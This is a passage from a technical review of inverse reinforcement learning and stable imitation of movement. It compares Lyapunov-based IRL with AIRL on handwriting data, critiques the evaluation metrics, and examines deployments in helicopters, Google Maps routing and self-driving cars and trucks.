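and gave the machine one input for each variable. They then solved for a drift that makes this V exactly the value function of an optimal control problem. Left alone, the resulting system settles at the goal from nearby and runs away from further out. Along the first axis, the boundary is at about 0.74.

The data were single short movements under the best policy, starting from points on a grid, with very little noise. The program searched over polynomials of degree 8, which have up to 42 coefficients here, although the true function has only five terms.

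| Where the data lay | Match with the true value function | Behaviour of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| No data (initial guess) | None | Runs away from outlying starts |
| 7×7 grid over one quarter of the square | Contours agree in that quarter only | Reaches the goal from everywhere |
| 7×14 grid over the left half | Contours agree in that half | Reaches the goal from everywhere |
| Grid over the whole square | Contours agree, with small deviations | Reaches the goal from everywhere |

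The certificate guarantees convergence outside the data, so seeing it mainly confirms that the software works. The middle column is more informative. It shows that the method recovered the shape of V only where it had data, so the shape came from the data and not from the choice of polynomials. In regions without data, the machine still reaches the goal, but its route may not resemble the expert's.

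Tesfazgi and colleagues judged the match by comparing contour plots and reported no numerical error. They also ran no other IRL method on this system. Because the correct answer is known here, such a comparison would have shown whether another method's failures came from its inferred cost function or from its policy.

### Handwriting on unstable dynamics

The comparison with standard IRL used the LASA handwriting set, which contains seven demonstrations of each of 30 letters and shapes that people drew on a tablet. All the demonstrations end at the same point. Tesfazgi and colleagues used 1,000 samples from each demonstration and scaled the data to a square from −1 to 1 on each axis.

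A pen stroke has no dynamics to control, so the experiments add an unstable drift made of cubic polynomials, chosen for each shape. They then treat the recorded stroke as the path of an agent steering against that drift.

The main baseline was adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a 2018 method that uses neural networks for both the reward and the policy. It learns from practice runs and needs no formula for the dynamics. The researchers trained AIRL five times per shape, for 1,000 iterations each, and kept the run that tracked the demonstrations best.

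The Lyapunov method reached the goal on all four shapes shown. AIRL diverged on the C and settled at a spurious attractor on the Z and the trapezoid. The table gives two measures of mismatch with the demonstrations, and lower is better for both.

| Shape | Outcome for AIRL | Mean squared error × 1,000: AIRL | Same: Lyapunov | Dynamic time warping: AIRL | Same: Lyapunov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
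| Angle | No failure reported | 3 | 11 | 69 | 36 |
| C | Diverged | 7 | 31 | 689 | 39 |
| Z | Spurious attractor | 11 | 30 | 293 | 47 |
| Trapezoid | Spurious attractor | 2 | 4 | 242 | 23 |
| Average of all 30 | No count given | 8 | 67 | 333 | 124 |

AIRL has the lower squared error in every row, including the shape on which it diverged. The Lyapunov method scores better in every row on dynamic time warping. It also scores better on piecewise curve mapping, which compares the geometry of two curves, with an average of 86 against 334 for AIRL.

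### How the scores can disagree

Mean squared error compares two paths at each moment. Dynamic time warping can stretch or compress time. It pairs the points of the two paths in order, choosing the pairing with the smallest total distance. Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues (2024) point out in *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery* that two paths tracing the same curve at different speeds have a warping distance of zero. They prefer dynamic time warping for robots because following the right path usually matters more than matching the speed.

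Suppose the expert's hand moves at constant speed along a straight line of length 1, recorded as 1,000 samples. One copy follows the same line at double speed, then stays at the end. Another matches the expert's timing but runs 0.1 to the side of the line.

| Copy | Mean squared distance | Dynamic time warping | Final distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right path, double speed | 0.083 | About 0.5 | 0 |
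| Right timing, 0.1 to the side | 0.01 | 100 | 0.1 |

The copy that reaches the goal has eight times the squared error of the copy that misses it. Something similar may have hurt the Lyapunov method's results. Tesfazgi and colleagues say the method sometimes skips part of a fast, complicated stroke and moves cautiously toward the goal.

Timing can't explain all of the disagreement. Dynamic time warping picks the pairing with the smallest total distance, so its result can't exceed the total from pairing the points moment by moment. With 1,000 points, that total is at most 1,000 times the root of the mean squared distance. For the C, a mean squared error of 0.007 in each coordinate gives a mean squared distance of 0.014, which limits the result to about 118, but AIRL's reported figure is 689. Its figures for the Z, the trapezoid and the average over all shapes also exceed their limits, which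 are about 148, 63 and 126.

So the two scores for AIRL cannot both describe the same 1,000-point paths. Perhaps the runs had different lengths, or the squared error came from shorter stretches. Tesfazgi and colleagues don't explain the mismatch, so AIRL's low squared error is weak evidence that it followed the strokes well, and the size of its disadvantage on the other measure is also uncertain. The plots of where its runs end don't depend on either score.

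Neither score measures whether the machine reaches the goal. A controller that copies all 1,000 samples perfectly and then moves away from the goal scores zero on both. Tesfazgi and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot be used to determine whether a task succeeds when success means reaching an exact state.

### How far the handwriting result goes

Adversarial IRL missed the goal on three of four shapes, even with the best of five training runs, which shows that it can fail on real human recordings. The results are weak evidence of how often it fails. Tesfazgi and colleagues present the four shapes as examples and give no count of failures for all 30. Even if the four had been drawn at random, three failures would fit a failure rate anywhere from 19 to 99 per cent.

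The four shapes also suit the Lyapunov method unusually well. Its average warping distance is 36 on these shapes and about 138 on the other 26, while AIRL averages 323 and 335. AIRL's high average on the other shapes doesn't settle whether it missed the goal on many of them too, because the Lyapunov method's scores show that a controller can reach the goal and still follow the stroke badly.

Some of the design favoured AIRL. Keeping only the best of five runs improves its scores, which makes its failures more striking. But the best run was chosen by how well it tracked, so a discarded run could have reached the goal despite tracking slightly worse.

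The invented dynamics favoured the Lyapunov method because they are polynomials, as its proof requires, and the method had access to their exact formula. They are also unstable, so a policy that applies too little control lets the state move away from the goal. On a robot arm with a built-in position controller, errors might shrink even under a policy that failed in this experiment.

The experiment doesn't identify why AIRL failed. Tesfazgi and colleagues note that AIRL performs only a few policy updates for each estimate of the reward, so the final policy may not be optimal for the final reward. Someone could test this by freezing the learned reward and training a new policy on it until it converges. If that policy reached the goal, the original failure would be due to unfinished training, and the remedy would be more computing. Otherwise, the reward or the discount would be at fault, and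 the remedy would be a constraint on the cost.

AIRL was also the only other IRL method in the comparison. The movement planner CLF-DM had lower average errors than the Lyapunov method on all three measures, including 70 against 124 on dynamic time warping. CLF-DM only plans a path, so Tesfazgi and colleagues reasonably set its scores apart, but its lower errors suggest that the Lyapunov method gives up some accuracy to get a stable controller. Since the group was testing its own method, an independent replication with several IRL methods would be very useful.

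### Counting missed goals

Researchers who work on stable movement models do count missed goals, and they use the same handwriting shapes. In *Let the Dynamics Flow*, Pérez-Dattari, Leiva and colleagues (2026) trained models that map each position to a velocity, then simulated 900 runs per model, including some that started outside the demonstrations. Each method had one model for each of the 30 shapes, for a total of 27,000 runs per method.

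| Method | Root-mean-square error | Runs that missed the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Copying with no stability constraint | 2.14 | 40.2% |
| PUMA, an earlier method with a penalty for instability | 2.20 | 0% |
| New method, with a penalty for instability | 2.40 | 0% |
| New method, with stability built into the network | 2.64 | 0% |
| Euclideanizing flows, with stability built in | 2.93 | 2.1% |
| CLF-DM, with a corrective term | 3.49 | 1.1% |

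The unconstrained model was the most accurate, but it missed the goal in two runs out of five. Accuracy was measured from the demonstrated starting points, while the misses came from the wider set of starts. Adding the penalty reduced accuracy by about 12 per cent and removed all the observed failures.

The unconstrained model also failed to reach the goal on other tasks. It failed in 28 per cent of runs when the demonstrations crossed each other, in 21 per cent of runs on a simulated pouring task that included the bottle's orientation, and in every run on a simulated chemical reaction with 1,682 state variables. On the reaction, the version with stability built in never failed, and the version with only a penalty failed in 2.3 per cent of runs.

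CLF-DM has a stability proof but still missed the goal on about 300 runs. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues attribute this to the simulation moving in discrete time steps, whereas the proof, like the one for the Lyapunov method, assumes continuous motion.

Di Marzo, Ramírez Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-CONDOR*, ran a similar test on tasks with several acceptable goals, such as grasping a box by either handle. They ran each model for 5,000 steps from each position on a 16×16 grid, and counted a failure if it ended more than 5 units (about 1 per cent of the workspace's width) from every goal. Training on imitation alone gave the lowest errors, but 17 per cent of runs failed with two goals and 37 per cent with three. Their full method had no failures and slightly higher errors. The imitation-only model's failure rate varied widely between tasks and training runs. With two goals, its standard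 deviation was 21 percentage points, larger than the average, so a single training run would give a poor estimate of the failure rate.

These models all copy motion without inferring a cost, so their failure rates can't be used to estimate those of IRL. Their results do show that a model can fit demonstrations closely and still miss the goal often. Inferring a cost could make misses less frequent, as it did on the linear machines, but the three handwriting failures show that it doesn't always prevent them.

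Experiments on IRL itself sometimes come close to the same design. In the tests for *ILCL* (2025), a method that learns constraints from demonstrations, each policy made 1,000 runs from random starting conditions. The competitors included two adversarial methods, Option-GAIL and Hier-AIRL. The tests also trained a new policy for each new environment, which is the kind of reuse that motivates IRL. Recording how many such runs end at the goal would take almost no extra computing. According to *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), systematic comparisons between cloning and adversarial imitation in controlled trajectory-learning settings remain limited.

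### How to measure convergence

A fair test has to account for starting states from which no policy can reach the goal. In the running example, the motor can't push harder than 1, so no policy can recover from a start beyond 5 in either direction. If an engineer draws starts evenly between −10 and 10, half the runs will fail whatever policy the program has learned. Running a well-designed reference controller from the same starts shows which failures were avoidable.

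A grid of starting states works for two state variables but soon becomes impractical as variables are added. Sixteen values per variable give 256 starts with two variables and about 17 million with six. Random starts scale better. If 300 random starts produce no failures, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of starts fail, however many variables there are. The tests could still miss a small region of failure, and if the machine often visits that region, it will fail often even though the average failure rate across random starts is low.

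Runs must be long enough to expose slow growth, but a controller that converges slowly can also look as if it is failing. A state that shrinks by 0.1 per cent a step still has 37 per cent of its initial size after 1,000 steps. Recording the distance from the goal at several times helps to distinguish slow convergence from slow growth. The run should also continue after the machine first arrives, since a machine that passes through the goal and keeps going hasn't converged.

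The ranking of methods can depend on how close to a goal a run must end to count as a success. In tests with two goals and a limit of 5 units, Di Marzo and colleagues found no failures for their own method and a failure rate of 0.31 per cent for a competitor, StableNODE. But their method's runs ended 3.1 units from the nearest goal on average, while StableNODE's ended 0.38 units away. With a limit of 2 units, at least 36 per cent of their method's runs would have failed, compared with at most 19 per cent of StableNODE's. Both bounds follow from the averages. A limit of 5 units may be adequate for grasping a handle but too loose for inserting a plug, so it is better to report the final distances than only the share of runs within one limit.

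Counting arrivals also doesn't measure the route. Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues illustrate this with a stable policy that starts from an unseen state and reaches the target along a path very different from the expert's. They design policies to have contractivity, a form of incremental stability in which the gap between any two runs eventually shrinks exponentially. Engineers can test for it by running the same controller twice, pushing the machine off course in one run, and recording the gap between the runs. The recording also shows how far the gap grows before it shrinks, which matters for safety.

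Finally, the results should include every training run and distinguish machines that diverge from those that stop in the wrong place or circle forever. A robot arm that stops short of a part wastes time, but one that accelerates away from it can hurt someone.

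## What use on machines and in services shows

Engineers have used demonstrations to shape the cost functions for a stunt helicopter, self-driving cars and trucks, and a worldwide route-planning service. In each case, something besides the inferred cost function helped the system perform well, so a good result is weaker evidence for that function than it seems.

### The Stanford helicopter

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) tried to make a radio-controlled helicopter flip, roll and fly fast sideways circles. They learned a model of the helicopter from flight data. They also needed a reward function, which penalized 24 features covering errors in the state, the size of the control inputs, changes in those inputs, and errors accumulated over time. To choose the weights for these features, they recorded a pilot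 flying and ran the 2004 apprenticeship-learning algorithm.

The inferred weights were "often unsafe to fly", so the group chose weights by hand. They kept the idea behind the algorithm, comparing each flight with the pilot's and adjusting the weights of the features that differed most. For example, one set of hand-chosen weights gave a controller that could flip indefinitely in the simulator but oscillated on the real helicopter. The pilot's flips didn't oscillate, so the group raised the penalty on changing the inputs.

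This is unusually direct evidence of trouble with inferred costs on a real machine, but the paper covers it in one sentence. It doesn't report how many sets of weights were unsafe, or whether the helicopter would have diverged, oscillated or just flown too roughly. Inference may not be the main cause, since some controllers built on hand-set costs were also unstable, for instance when the group put too much weight on accumulated position error.

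In later work, the group used demonstrations to infer a path instead of a cost. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) aligned about five good demonstrations of each manoeuvre in time and estimated the path the pilot had intended. They then chose a cost that penalised departures from that path. A fairly wide range of costs worked, which they attributed to the path being very close to one the helicopter could fly.

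The helicopter flew whole airshows this way. Its root-mean-square position error was 3.29 metres on the first airshow and fell to 1.75 metres after the group used data from the helicopter's own flights to improve the model. It also landed 25 times with the engine off and was never damaged, though 25 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11 per cent. A safety pilot had to hold down a switch for the computer to fly, and could take over by letting go.

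### Replanning from the current state

A controller computed before the flight relied on an approximation of the dynamics that held only near the planned path. A gust of wind could push the helicopter to where the approximation was poor. The computer therefore replanned 20 times a second:

1. It estimated the helicopter's current state from the sensors.
2. It computed the best actions for the next two seconds. To account for the rest of the manoeuvre, it added a charge for the state at the end of the two seconds, based on a calculation made before the flight.
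3. It sent only the first action to the helicopter.
4. A twentieth of a second later it started again, using the previous plan as a first guess.

If the calculation didn't settle within three rounds, the computer fell back on the controller from before the flight.

Replanning corrects for wind and modelling errors because each plan starts from where the machine really is. It doesn't guarantee that the machine will reach its goal. Take the running example, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), with the cost 0.05x² + u² and no discount, and suppose the controller makes a new plan at every step:

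| Steps in each plan | Charge for the final state | State multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 1.07 |
| 10 | None | 0.78 |
| 3 | The full remaining cost, 0.58x² | 0.76 |

In the first row, a hard push raises the total cost over three steps, so every plan delays it. The state grows by 7 per cent a step even when the machine follows its plans exactly. A longer plan or a good estimate of the remaining cost fixes this. The helicopter's estimate was only approximate, and Abbeel and colleagues say they know of no guarantee that their planning method converges.

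### Route choice in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a far larger application. Google's researchers used 110 million recorded trips to infer a reward for travelling along each of about 200 million road segments. They then checked how often the route with the highest total reward exactly matched the one a traveller had taken. For driving, the share of exact matches rose from 43 per cent, using travel times with hand-tuned penalties, to 50 per cent, a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, tested in nine cities, the relative gain was 24.1 per cent.

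All the trips came from people using navigation, some of whom were presumably following the old system's suggestions. If so, the comparison favoured the old system.

The study also gives an exact condition under which a maximum-entropy policy on a road map fails to reach the destination. The maximum-entropy formula sums e^(−cost) over every path to the destination, including paths that loop. Suppose every segment leads to two others, each at cost c. Each extra segment doubles the number of paths but multiplies the weight of each by e^(−c), so the total weight of paths of a given length is multiplied by 2e^(−c) with each added segment. The sum is finite only if this factor is below 1, which means c must be above ln 2, or about 0.69.

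For a real map, the researchers put e^(−cost) for every permitted move between segments into a matrix, leaving out the destination. The sum of the path weights is finite if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1. If it is above 1, the weight of the wandering paths grows without limit as the program includes longer ones, and the probability of turning into the destination shrinks to zero, so the resulting policy never arrives. An engineer can often rule this out quickly by adding up the entries in each row, because the largest eigenvalue must be below 1 if every row's total is below 1.

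In practice, when costs came close to zero during training, the calculation sometimes failed to converge and the measure of fit jumped. The researchers managed this by carefully choosing starting values, learning rates and stopping rules. Their own algorithm avoids the problem by using the random policy for only a limited number of steps and the lowest-cost path after that.

Users of the service get their routes from a graph search, never from the random policy. The search finds the path to the destination with the lowest total stored cost. The researchers constrain these costs never to be negative, so if the map is right, every route the search returns reaches the destination. The inferred costs affect only which route it returns for a human driver to follow.

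The costs didn't transfer especially well, even between road networks. The researchers trained a separate model for each region, and accuracy fell when they used one region's model in another.

Some off-road robots divide the work in a similar way. In *Trailblazer*, Viswanath, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) learned maps of travel cost from expert demonstrations, using a version of the A* search algorithm that lets the costs be trained through it. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) used training data that included 1,130 km of driven paths. At two sites, a wheeled robot using the resulting planner travelled distances within 5.5 per cent of a human's. Distance helps measure the quality of a route, but not how the robot would recover after sliding off it.

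### Self-driving cars in Las Vegas

*DriveIRL* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2023) describes the first published planner based on IRL to drive a car in dense city traffic. The planner proposes many paths, scores them with a learned model, and passes the best one to a separate controller that steers the car. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) later tested this planner and several variants over 536 miles of public roads in Las Vegas, with a safety driver in the car.

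The scorer learned from 1,360 hours of expert driving to recognise the candidate closest to what the human did. It uses the maximum-entropy formula, but the sum runs over a finite list of candidates, so the eigenvalue problem can't arise. The tests covered only staying in a lane, keeping a distance from the car ahead and stopping at traffic lights.

One variant adds a safety filter, which works as follows:

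1. The planner proposes candidate paths.
2. A prediction model forecasts how other road users will move.
3. The filter removes the candidates that look likely to end in a collision.
4. The scorer picks the most human-like of the remaining paths.
5. The car begins to follow that path, and the process starts again a fraction of a second later.

Another variant replaces the original list of candidates with paths from a tree search. The search tries sequences of changes in acceleration and rates them with a hand-written function that heavily penalizes hitting the car ahead or running a red light. The scorer then chooses among up to 100 of the most promising paths.

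| Planner | Miles driven | Miles per safety takeover | Miles per report of slow driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original candidates, learned scorer | 64.3 | 1.43 | 5.85 |
| The same with a safety filter | 87.9 | 6.76 | 2.84 |
| Tree search without the scorer | 115.8 | 7.68 | No reports |
| Tree search with the scorer | 268.4 | 17.89 | 134.2 |

With the filter, the car went almost five times as far between takeovers, but the test team complained of slow driving twice as often. Most of the original candidate paths accelerated or braked too much for the situation. After the filter removed the dangerous ones, few good paths were left to score, and sometimes none.

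The last two rows come close to isolating the effect of the inferred cost. Adding the scorer to the same search more than doubled the distance between takeovers. So an inferred cost can make driving safer when something else limits the options it scores, though each row has only about 15 takeovers.

The full system tested by Tomov and colleagues reduced safety takeovers about 12-fold compared with the original planner. They describe it as nearly two orders of magnitude safer, but that is true only of takeovers to avoid hitting the car ahead, which fell from one every 2.57 miles to none in 268 miles.

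Takeovers also depend on the safety driver's judgement as much as on the car's behaviour. When the team replayed the takeovers in simulation, a substantial number would not have led to a collision if the driver had not stepped in. Collisions are no better as a measure, because the driver is there to step in before one happens, and the road test then can't show where the car would have ended up.

The tests also showed how replanning can go wrong. The tree search planned as if the car had already carried out its previous command, but one of the tracking controllers was too slow to make that true. Tomov and colleagues suspect that the planner kept commanding slightly more braking before the car had responded, until the controller caught up and braked hard. With this controller, the car braked harshly every 5.17 miles, compared with every 9.16 miles with a faster one. The original planner started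 each plan from the car's measured position, and it did better with the slower controller.

### Staying within limits and reaching the goal

A safety filter can keep a machine within its limits without bringing it to its goal. Suppose the learned policy in the running example is u = −0.1x, so the state grows by 10 per cent a step. A filter changes each action as little as possible to keep the state within 4 of the goal. Starting from 1, the state reaches 4 after 15 steps. The policy alone would then let it grow to 4.4, so the filter strengthens each action just enough to hold the state at 4 forever, which creates a spurious attractor there.

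Even the limit holds only if the filter checks far enough ahead. Suppose the limit is 5.5 and the motor can't push harder than 1. A filter that checks only the next step will let the state pass 5, beyond which the motor can't stop its growth. A step or two later, no available action keeps the state below 5.5. A sound filter allows only states from which the system can stay within the limit indefinitely. For a car, that also depends on correctly predicting what other road users will do.

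Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, uses hard constraints of this kind. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, explains that the software proposes many possible behaviours, ranks them with a reward learned from expert drivers, and repeats this many times a second. He names maximum-entropy IRL as one of the core techniques. The software considers only paths a truck can physically drive, and it enforces "invariants", properties that must remain true after every decision, such as staying on the road. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, gives stopping at red lights as another example.

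*The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora's trucks had driven 440,000 miles autonomously by June 2026. Production is also growing, and FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) gives a target rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026.

Those miles can't all be credited to the inferred reward. Bagnell and Urmson described their own company's software two years earlier, and it may have changed since. They also give no figures for how often the invariants override the learned ranking. If that happens often, the mileage is mainly evidence for the invariants.

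### Disturbances, rare situations and people

When a machine runs close to the edge of its region of attraction, a small disturbance can keep it from ever recovering. With the limited motor, recovering from a knock that moves the state to 4.9, just inside the boundary, takes about 20 steps at full power before the normal policy can take over. An engineer who has only watched the machine in normal use cannot tell where this boundary is.

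In 2006, Abbeel and colleagues found a similar problem with the helicopter. An error in orientation made their model less accurate, which made the next control inputs less suitable and the error larger. On the circling manoeuvres, controllers without a correction for accumulated heading error drifted 20 to 40 degrees off and often failed entirely.

Demonstrations are least helpful in rare situations. Bagnell gives the example of a vehicle coming the wrong way down a motorway. Expert drivers may never have met one, and those who have may have reacted badly. Cleaning the data can remove even more examples of rare situations. Google's researchers removed trips that were unusually long or contained loops, which makes sense for learning normal preferences but also discards some trips in which people got lost and recovered.

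It is harder to make a learned policy converge safely when people are in contact with the robot. Someone working beside a robot arm can bump it into a state that no demonstration covers, and may be standing in its path as it swings back. In a rehabilitation robot, the patient's limb is part of the moving system, so the dynamics change whenever the patient tenses or relaxes, which can invalidate a Lyapunov certificate.

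Stopping is usually a good enough fallback for a robot arm on a bench, but it doesn't work for a helicopter in the middle of a flip, and it could be dangerous for a truck in fast traffic or a robot supporting a patient's weight. These machines need a controller that can return them to a safe state, which a filter that only forbids bad actions doesn't provide.

None of these reports traces an accident to an inferred cost function. This is only weak evidence of safety, because safety drivers and pilots were there to prevent accidents, and developers have little incentive to publish failures. Even after a crash, investigators would find it hard to separate the effect of the cost function from those of the planner, the tracking controller and the filter. A developer could do this more easily in simulation by starting the same software from hundreds of disturbed states with the filter and fallback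 switched off, once with the inferred cost function and once with a hand-written one, and counting how many runs recover with each.
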